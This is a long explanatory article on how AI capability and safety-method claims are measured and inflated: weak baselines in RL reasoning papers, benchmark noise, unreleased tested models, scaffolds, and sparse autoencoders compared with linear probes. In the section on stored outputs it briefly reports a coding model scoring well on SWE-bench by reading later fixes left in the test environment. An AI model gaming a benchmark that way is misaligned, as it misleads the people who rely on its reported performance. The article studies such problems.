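Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) show how large this effect can be in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on copies of a single maths problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the score after training on 1,209 problems. In an experiment reported in an appendix, they rewarded the model for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong, and the score still reached 65.0%. The model therefore made about three-quarters of the gain without any information about which answers were correct.

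Before training, the model often left out the box, but it also often failed to reach the correct answer. Only 60% of its responses had a box, and when a second language model searched the responses for the correct answer anywhere, it found it in just 35.8%. Up to about 40% of the responses trailed off into repetition.

A better prompt can fix much of this without training. When Wang and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the same example gave 79.2%. However, four worked examples chosen by Qwen's developers gave only 59.2%, so finding a prompt this good may require a search.

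### Seven papers with low starting scores

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores, measured before training, in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared these with scores published by Qwen's developers or in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many open models under one standard setup. Most of the seven papers reported starting scores that were significantly too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when measured correctly. Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*, so the two studies are not independent.

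One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that Qwen models improved even when a coin flip decided each reward. The table compares scores from two of the papers with the standard measurement. All scores are percentages on MATH-500.

| Model and training | Reported before | Reported after | Before, in the standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one example | 36.0 | 73.6 | 51.7 |
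| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, one example | 71.0 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | 49.4 | 70.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards | 49.4 | 78.5 | 64.3 |

In the second row, the paper reports a gain of 9 points, but its final score is still 5 points below the correct starting score, even though it used the training checkpoint that scored best on this benchmark. DeepSeek-R1-Distill writes long solutions, and the standard setup allowed it 32,768 tokens per answer. A lower token limit is one possible explanation for the paper's starting score of 71.0%.

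Subtracting the last column from the reported score after training may not give the true gain, because the standard setup might raise that score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models. They acknowledge that Qwen's official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models may not have had. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

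Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning, using the same setup in which the base model scored 64.3%. The trained versions scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%, gains of 12 to 15 points. The 78.5% in the table's last row is similar and would be a gain of 14.2 points over 64.3%, so the standard setup probably raises scores after training very little. About half of the reported 29.1-point gain from correct rewards was therefore probably real, and the rest came from the low starting score.

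### How the criticised researchers responded

The June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, tests its own starting model, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with five prompts. The model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, 61.6% with the prompt from the Hochlehnert study, and 68.8% with a paragraph of lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin used as filler text. The Latin thus added 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as the 21.4 points from training with random rewards. More readable answers do not explain the Latin prompt's higher score, since the grading program could read only 84.1% of answers with that prompt, compared with 93.1% with the Hochlehnert prompt.

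The Spurious Rewards team wrote in a post accompanying the paper that its results held across several prompts. The direction of the effect may hold, but its size must depend on which starting score a reader subtracts. The paper's February 2026 revision keeps the 21.4-point figure, but Shao and colleagues now warn in the abstract that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any genuine improvement in capability.

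The revised abstract also explains how random rewards can change a model. GRPO limits how far one update can shift a token's probability, and this limit tends to favour whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes Python code in its solutions, although it cannot run the code. Under random rewards, the share of solutions with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without, 28.0%. At those rates, the shift to code would add only about 8 points, so other changes must have contributed. Less repetition is plausibly one of them, because rewarding the model only for avoiding repetition also raised its score.

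### Gains that survived a standard evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much the evaluation setup can change a score, using nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing only the sampling temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters moved its average score on AIME 2024, a 30-question American school competition, by up to 8 points. Some of that difference may be chance. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 6 points and each cluster's score averages ten runs, the highest and lowest of five clusters should differ by about 4 points even on identical hardware.

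They then retested published models with one software package on one type of rented machine, choosing the best temperature for each model. They averaged scores over ten runs with different seeds for the small exams and three for the larger sets. The table shows a selection.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, before** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
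| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

Most gains from further training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill disappeared. The three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but none was significantly better than the model it started from. DeepScaleR still improved by about 8 points on both exams, more than three times the standard error in each case, and by about 3 points on two larger sets. It hardly improved on a sixth benchmark, Minerva.

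FastCuRL's 4.7-point gain on the 2025 exam is about 2.3 standard errors, which would pass an ordinary significance test before any correction for the number of models tested. The result is therefore less clear than Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest when they conclude that its gain on the 2024 exam did not carry over significantly to 2025.

Reinforcement learning on base models did better. LIMR and Oat-Zero kept gains of 12 and 15 points on MATH-500, but both still scored below Qwen's own Instruct version, which anyone could already download. That version is the right baseline for someone choosing a model, but testing whether the training worked requires a comparison with the base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the more general Qwen2.5-7B, beat that model's Instruct version on five of the six benchmarks.

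Supervised training on solutions written by larger models gave more consistent gains. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the Instruct model it started from. These models had a stronger model to copy, so their gains don't show that supervised training is the better method in general.

### Noise in a 30-question exam

Each question on a 30-question exam is worth 3.3 points. For a model that gets 30% right, the standard error of one run is

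√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points.

The difference between two such runs on separate exams has a standard error of nearly 12 points, so a reported rise from 30% to 40%, with one run before training and one after, could easily be chance.

The 8.4 points combine luck in answering with luck in which questions the exam contains. Let p_i be the model's chance of solving question i, p̄ the average chance and n the number of questions. Then

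p̄(1 − p̄)/n = [average of p_i(1 − p_i)]/n + [variance of p_i]/n.

The first term on the right comes from chance in the model's answers, and the second from chance in which questions were chosen. Averaging over repeated runs divides the first term by the number of runs but doesn't change the second.

Suppose the model always solves 6 of the 30 questions, never solves 18, and has an even chance on the other 6. Its average is 30%. Luck in answering has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, close to the 4.8 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024. Luck in the questions contributes 7.3 points. Ten runs cut the first figure to 1.3, but the total falls only from 8.4 to 7.4. (The paper's text mentions standard deviations of up to 15 points between seeds. With 30 independent answers the maximum is 9.1, so that figure is probably a range.)

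Testing two models on the same exam cancels some of the luck in which questions it contains. How much it cancels depends on how evenly the improvement is spread across the questions. If the new model gains 10 points by solving three more questions in every run, repeated runs will confirm the gain on that exam but can't show whether it would appear on another.

A second exam directly tests whether a gain extends beyond the first. DeepScaleR improved by similar amounts on the 2024 and 2025 exams, which is stronger evidence of a real gain than ten more runs on the 2024 exam would be. LIMR gained 10 points on the 2024 exam but lost about 1 on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such drops as overfitting to the older exam.

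More evaluation runs also cannot correct a bad prompt or remove leaked questions from a model's training data. They don't measure how much scores would vary if the models were retrained, because all ten runs used the same trained copy of each model.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Even a correctly measured gain may come from a model using abilities it already had. Most experiments testing this involve open models with at most 8 billion parameters and fairly short training. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that such training adds no new reasoning ability, but they limit this hypothesis to the amount of compute available to open projects. We cannot infer from results at this scale what the much longer training of leading commercial models adds.

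In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested when weak or meaningless rewards are enough. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model on maths and on logic puzzles. The table gives Qwen's scores on MATH-500, on a set of puzzles called Operation, and on SynLogic, which has 35 kinds of artificial puzzle.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Operation | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 |
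| Correct answers | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 |
| Correct answers, one selected example | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the right format | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 |

They conclude that training on one example or with a random reward works mainly when the model can already solve the task in some of its attempts. The correct starting score weakens the evidence from maths. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.6% on MATH-500, and the models trained with random and format rewards scored lower than that after training.

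SynLogic provides better evidence that training can add to what a model can do. Rewarding format alone left the score at 1.5%, so learning the format cannot explain the 41-point gain from correct rewards. Training on a single puzzle improved performance on that kind of puzzle but not on others. The model still needed some early successes to learn from.

Leaked test questions could also explain why random rewards work. Wu, Zhang and colleagues note that the surprising results come mostly from Qwen2.5 models on a few well-known maths benchmarks. When *Mirage or Method?* gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the model completed 21.2% of them word for word. It completed none of the Operation puzzles this way, yet random rewards nearly doubled its score on them. Leakage may inflate the maths results, but random rewards can raise scores without leakage.

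Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined the model's solutions to find the source of its gain from reinforcement learning. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 120 AIME questions in 10.0% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3%. Both figures average 16 attempts per question with the same prompt and output limit. The base model scored between 8.2% and 10.3% in other runs, so the gain is much larger than that variation.

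They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. A fixed rule that inserted "Wait", another word the trained model tends to use, lowered the score to 4.5%. An opening word can therefore produce part of the gain from training, but most of the gain came from later token choices that the simple rules could not reproduce.

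The trained model's advantage disappeared when both models had many attempts. With 256 attempts per question, the base model solved 61.6% of the questions at least once and the trained model 61.4%. According to Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026), researchers first noticed this pattern while developing GRPO. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a question from 2% to 30%. That is a large improvement if the model gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts even the base model would succeed over 99% of the time.

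A tie at 256 attempts is still weak evidence that the base model could already reason to the same answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The base model also gives more varied answers than the trained model, which makes it more likely to get the right one by chance. When the base model succeeds only after many attempts, checking the reasoning in its correct solutions would show how often it guessed.

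## Testing capability claims about models outsiders cannot rerun

Hochlehnert and colleagues could correct inflated gains in maths because anyone can download the models they tested. For their strongest models, companies usually publish scores without releasing everything that produced them. Outsiders may lack the weights (the model's trained parameters), the training data, the exact version that earned the score, the scaffold or the computing budget. A scaffold is the software around a language model that gives it tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Some checks remain possible in each case:

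| What outsiders lack | What they can still do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Send the model new questions through an online service, or recheck outputs that someone has stored |
| Training data | Test on questions the developer has never seen, as ARC Prize did with its hidden tasks for HRM |
| Exact version | Test the version on sale, and limit the conclusion to that version |
| Scaffold | Run every model in one public scaffold, after confirming that it can reproduce a published score |
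| Computing budget | Measure the score at several budgets and compare models at equal cost |

### Google's chip-placement system

A computer chip contains large blocks, such as memories, called macros, and up to millions of small components called standard cells. The position of the macros affects the chip's speed, power use and length of wiring. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, described a network that Google had trained to position them by reinforcement learning. The network places macros one at a time on a grid, and a conventional program then places the standard cells. Training rewards the network for a low value of

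cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Outside testers later used these weights, on the advice of Google engineers. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that their method took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts on all key measures. They also reported better results than both the academic program RePlAce and simulated annealing. Annealing moves and swaps macros at random and keeps the changes that lower the cost. Early on, it also accepts some changes that raise the cost, which helps it escape from poor arrangements.

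Outsiders could not rerun the main experiment because it used secret blocks from Google's own AI processors, called TPUs. Google pretrained the network on 20 of these blocks and tested it on others. It released code in 2022, with two components available only as compiled programs, and added a pretrained network in 2024, announced in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

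Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, ran the released code on other designs and found that it did not beat a carefully built version of annealing. Google's method was also slower, taking 32.31 hours compared with 12.5 for annealing and 0.05 for a commercial tool from Cadence, according to Communications of the ACM.

Google's researchers replied that this was not their method. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) objected that the critics had left out pretraining, although learning from earlier chips is the method's main advantage. They said that on one public design, a network without pretraining had needed 48 hours to approach what a pretrained one produced in 6. They also said the critics had used 26 programs to generate practice layouts where Google had used 512, used 8 graphics processors where Google had used 16, stopped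 training too early, and tested on older chip technologies. Despite more than ten requests, they added, the critics had not shared the files needed to repeat the critics' main results.

The objection about pretraining is strong because a rerun that omits a method's main component tests a different method. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the work for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They started from Google's pretrained network, raised the number of practice programs to 256, doubled the recommended number of training rounds and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. They kept 8 graphics processors because Google's researchers had recommended that setup in a later paper. They also strengthened annealing by periodically copying the best layouts over the worst ones.

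One of the designs was the only 7-nanometre test case that Google had made public, a processor called Ariane:

| Method | Cost (lower is better) | Estimated wire, metres | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own reference run | 0.787 | Not published | Not published |
| Google's pretrained network, trained further | 0.761 | 0.94 | 55 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 | 11 |
| Commercial tool | 0.946 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
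| Human experts | 1.126 | 0.93 | Not given |

The critics' run of Google's method got a better (lower) score than Google's own run, so poor training can't explain the result on this design. Annealing's score was better by 0.011, which is about one standard deviation between repeated runs on a similar design, so the two methods roughly tied on the measure both were minimising. But annealing used 14% less wire and finished in a fifth of the time, without graphics processors.

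The critics' nine other tests covered three designs in three technologies. Annealing had a lower cost than Google's pretrained network in six of them and shorter wires in seven. The network had the lower cost in all three tests of the design with the most standard cells. It also had better timing than annealing in six of the nine tests by the critics' count, but in five by the figures in their results table.

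The timing results are weak evidence for either side because they vary so much between runs. On one version of Ariane, signals missed their deadlines by a total of 105 nanoseconds in the pretrained network's layout and 141 in the annealing layout. But when Cheng and colleagues ran annealing on that version with ten different seeds, the total averaged 94 nanoseconds, and the run used in the main comparison was the worst of the ten.

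The cost also poorly predicts the quality of a finished chip. Across 30 layouts, its rank correlation was 0.40 with final wire length and only 0.09 with total timing delays. The commercial tool, which is not designed to minimise this cost, produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine tests.

The second rerun therefore addresses most of Google's objections, and the public evidence does not support a general advantage over well-tuned annealing. That evidence doesn't establish whether the network is better on Google's own blocks, which may resemble the 20 pretraining blocks more than academic designs do. Goldie and colleagues report a blind internal study in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. The network beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. They say that licence terms prevent a public comparison with those products. Google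 has also used the network's layouts in several generations of TPU, which shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not that annealing would have done worse.

Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Kahng helped develop RePlAce and Google's researchers are defending their own invention. Google could provide better evidence without revealing any TPU design by running the best version of its method on the public designs and publishing the layouts. Anyone with the standard industry software could then measure them. Madden, a critic, made a similar proposal in Communications of the ACM.

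### When the tested model is not the released one

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*) of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written for Epoch AI. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the launch that every model then available scored below 2%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Chen added that o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a great deal of computation per problem.

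*OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the o3 model OpenAI released in April 2025. Epoch, quoted in GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), said OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems. OpenAI's score may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computation than the one it had tested.

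A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, while 10% on 290 problems is 29. If the later set contained the earlier one, the released model can't have scored 25% on the earlier set, so the choice of problems does not explain the gap by itself. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because the difference is about four standard errors.

That leaves the model, the scaffold and the computing budget. Only OpenAI or an evaluator working inside the company could separate their effects, by running both the December model and the released one under both setups. The December score may be correct for the system tested, but Chen's comparison with 2% was misleading because it set a model with an exceptional budget beside models without one. The released o3 still scored about five times as high as the previous best, which is a real gain but much smaller than the announcement implied.

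OpenAI's access to the questions is another reason for doubt. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see the solutions, except for a holdout set. This access is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the released model's 10% score makes wholesale memorisation unlikely. The clearest check is to see whether scores drop more for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models when moving from the other problems to the holdout set.

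Benchmark questions can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so scores from before and after the update are not comparable.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and announced that an experimental chat version had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people choose between two anonymous answers. That score placed it second. The downloadable version was a different model, so outsiders did not have the weights that had earned the score. When LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd.

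Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement. It said that it tests many custom variants and that this one was optimised for conversation. It denied training on test sets and attributed early complaints about uneven quality to services that had not yet set up the model properly. LMArena responded that Meta should have said more clearly that the model was customised to appeal to voters, and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could read the answers. Meta's score was real, but it belonged to a model that nobody could download. People discovered the mismatch within days because the released weights were public.

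### Scaffolds and hosting services

The same version of a model can get very different scores depending on its scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reports of real faults in Python software. A model must write a fix for each, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. If one company reports 72% in its own scaffold and another reports 65% in a different one, those numbers don't show which model is better.

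The setup matters less on simpler tests. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and Epoch AI found that an open model scored between 74% and 80% on it with various prompts and temperatures. With so few questions, the standard error of one score is about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the test with the same setup.

Evaluators can reasonably choose a scaffold in two ways, which test different claims. They can compare the models themselves by giving every model the same simple scaffold, though it may suit some models better than others. Or they can compare what users can get by giving each model the best product available for it, but developers who adjust a scaffold to one model can easily end up tuning it on the benchmark. The studies of Transformer modifications faced the same choice between one shared recipe and separate tuning.

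An evaluator who doesn't know what scaffold a developer used can first try to reproduce a published score. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a report on a coding benchmark, the Center for AI Safety ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own coding tool and reproduced the company's figures. A match makes it unlikely that faults in the evaluator's setup are lowering the scores, but it doesn't show that the setup suits other companies' models equally well.

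The service that hosts a model can affect its score even more than the scaffold does. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI's results for the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond ranged from about 80% on the best services to below 40% on the worst. Some services cut answers short or returned nothing. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids, so ordinary published scores should vary less. Still, an outsider who tests an open model through one cheap service may get a low score because of the service rather than the model.

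Scores on the same benchmark can also cover different problems. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for o3 and a smaller model because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. Epoch AI uses 484 problems. It also significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, so a newer score may be higher than an older one partly because of the scaffold.

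### Outputs that anyone can check

Outsiders can check some claims from stored outputs, without access to the model. A small model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer then noticed that the test environment contained each project's full history, including later fixes, which the model had read for the answers.

Stored outputs can also show whether a benchmark measures the right thing. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined fixes by five AI models from Epoch AI's saved runs. METR paid four people who maintain the software to judge whether they would accept the fixes. They would have rejected many that had passed the automatic tests. METR also included the original human fixes, which help to show how strict the judges were. The review covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and 3 of its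 12 projects.

A formal proof is the strongest case because its correctness doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, so outsiders can check it without access to the model. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in November 2026 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge released the proof on November 20 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the 17 million lines as correct after several independent checks. With any formal proof, people also have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but the statement is a tiny part of the file.

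The certificate does not establish how much of the work Claude did. Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude moved far ahead near the end. This is testimony from an employee of the company that makes Claude. Records of the conversations would show which ideas came from whom, and records of computing use would show the cost. To find out whether Claude could have done it without an expert, someone would have to give it a similar problem to solve alone.

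The same distinction applies to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Wright's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (2026), OpenAI used an unreleased model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can check the proof by computer but can't check that description. According to Live Science's September 2026 article *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The article also covers a dispute over credit, which checking the proof can't resolve. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

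Readers also can't tell from a correct output how often the model failed. If a company gives its model 100 open problems and publishes only the 3 it solves, all 3 proofs may be correct, but readers won't know that the success rate was 3%.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

A low score needs the same scrutiny as a high one, because the model may have failed for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *GSM-Symbolic*, published in October 2024 by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, questioned whether language models really reason. Its GSM-NoOp experiment added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic questions. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. The paper concluded that the models were matching patterns.

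Apple did not release the altered questions, so researchers who re-audited the result in 2026 had to create new ones. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to add an irrelevant remark to each of 1,000 questions, following Apple's three published examples, and 945 of the results were usable. The drop on these was almost the same as in the original study, but many of the remarks could reasonably change the answer. For example, one question asked how many points a basketball player scored. The added remark was that three of the baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which might well lead a careful student to subtract three points.

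The researchers then asked another model, GPT-5.5, to pick out the remarks that were truly irrelevant, such as one about some of the boys and girls in a question being siblings. It kept 117 of the 945. On those questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 points for each of the three models tested, a drop indistinguishable from no change. One of the three was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the difference from the original study is explained by the questions rather than by progress since then.

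With only 117 questions, the re-audit could have missed a real drop of a few points, but not a 30-point drop. A more serious objection is that GPT-5.5 may have rejected exactly the remarks that tend to mislead language models, in which case the filter removed hard questions along with unfair ones. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12% and often disagreed with GPT-5.5, yet the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. A better test would be to give the rejected questions to people and see whether they also use the added numbers, which would mean the questions were ambiguous, or ignore them, which would mean the models had a real weakness.

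The re-audit makes the original conclusion doubtful, but it can't prove that Apple's own questions were ambiguous, since nobody outside Apple can inspect them. A claim that a model lacks an ability should rest on questions that people answer correctly and on a serious attempt to get the model's best performance.

### The minimum disclosure

A capability comparison is interpretable if its publisher gives the following for every model in it, including the baselines:

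- the exact version, and whether outsiders can use it
- the version of the test, how many questions counted towards the score, and who had access to them beforehand
- the prompt, tools and scaffold, preferably as code
- the computing budget for each question, the number of attempts, and how the system chose its final answer
- the number of runs and the spread between them
- which scores the publisher measured and which it copied
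- enough questions and outputs for others to look for ambiguous wording, grading errors and leaked answers

Epoch AI provides much of this for FrontierMath. It publishes its prompt, its code and its limit of one million tokens per problem, and it discloses OpenAI's funding. It keeps most of the problems private but has released twelve, with records of models' attempts at them. A company could do the same for its own scores without releasing weights or training data. If it doesn't disclose which version it tested or the budget it used, readers should assume that the released model may score lower, as o3 and Llama 4 did.

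## Testing safety methods against simple alternatives

Researchers also claim gains for methods meant to make models safer, such as detecting harmful requests, steering what a model writes or removing dangerous knowledge. The baseline for a safety method is the simplest thing a developer could do instead. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop giving medical advice. It could put an instruction in the prompt, add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, or train the model a little further on examples of the desired behaviour (fine-tuning). To spot requests for medical advice, it could train a linear classifier on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads. Sometimes the simplest alternative is a more capable model with no special method.

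### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are the safety-related tool that researchers have compared most thoroughly with simple alternatives. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of a few thousand numbers, x. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites x as a combination of a few items from a much longer list of features:

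z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here z has one entry per feature, often between 16,000 and a million in all, and the function σ sets the weak entries to zero. One common version is trained to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of non-zero entries in z),

so it must reconstruct x accurately from few features. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. After training, a language model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, recall the best-known example, in which Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot bring the bridge into all its answers.

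Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder's features match the concepts a model uses. In the conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so practical tasks are a better test.

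### Detecting concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Google's open model Gemma-2-9B on each text and kept the activations at the last token. For the autoencoder, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The five baselines used the raw activations, and each had ten hyperparameter settings. They were logistic regression with and without compression of the inputs, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and an MLP.

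For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the autoencoder classifiers. Comparing the two test scores shows what a practitioner would gain from adding the autoencoder classifiers. With plenty of data, an autoencoder classifier had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

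Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the features to help more when the data was poor. They therefore repeated the test with as few as two training examples, and with one class as rare as 5%. Neither change produced a meaningful average gain. With up to half of the training labels flipped, the autoencoder did no better than logistic regression. Nor did it cope better when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the texts were translated into French. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

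An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for autoencoders by combining features from every token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a sample of tasks, the autoencoder's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines were still using only the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole text, the win rate fell to 8.7%. The exact rates are uncertain, because the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins on 46 tasks but the paper mentions 60. In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline, and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

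In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task closer to safety, recognising requests with harmful intent. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some reworded in ways absent from the training data. A linear classifier on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the new requests. The best single autoencoder feature did worse. Combinations of up to about 20 features nearly matched the linear classifier on familiar requests but fell behind on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

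Part of the problem was that the reconstruction x̂ lost information. A linear classifier trained on x̂ instead of x had an AUC 0.048 lower on the new requests, or 0.039 lower after the extra chat training.

Two things make this result less damaging for autoencoders. The baseline scored 0.999, so the autoencoder had almost no room to beat it. The autoencoder also helped expose a flaw in the data. While inspecting its features, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the most useful responded to question marks, because only the harmless training requests contained questions. They removed such clues from the data, which probably made the linear classifier more reliable on new requests as well.

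The two studies share two researchers, so they are not independent. But the DeepMind team built the autoencoders that both studies used on Gemma, so any bias would probably have favoured autoencoders. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team made basic autoencoder research a lower priority.

### Steering a model

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma models. They took the concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model helped produce 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept.

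To score steering, another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The table shows averages for a selection of methods.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
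|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
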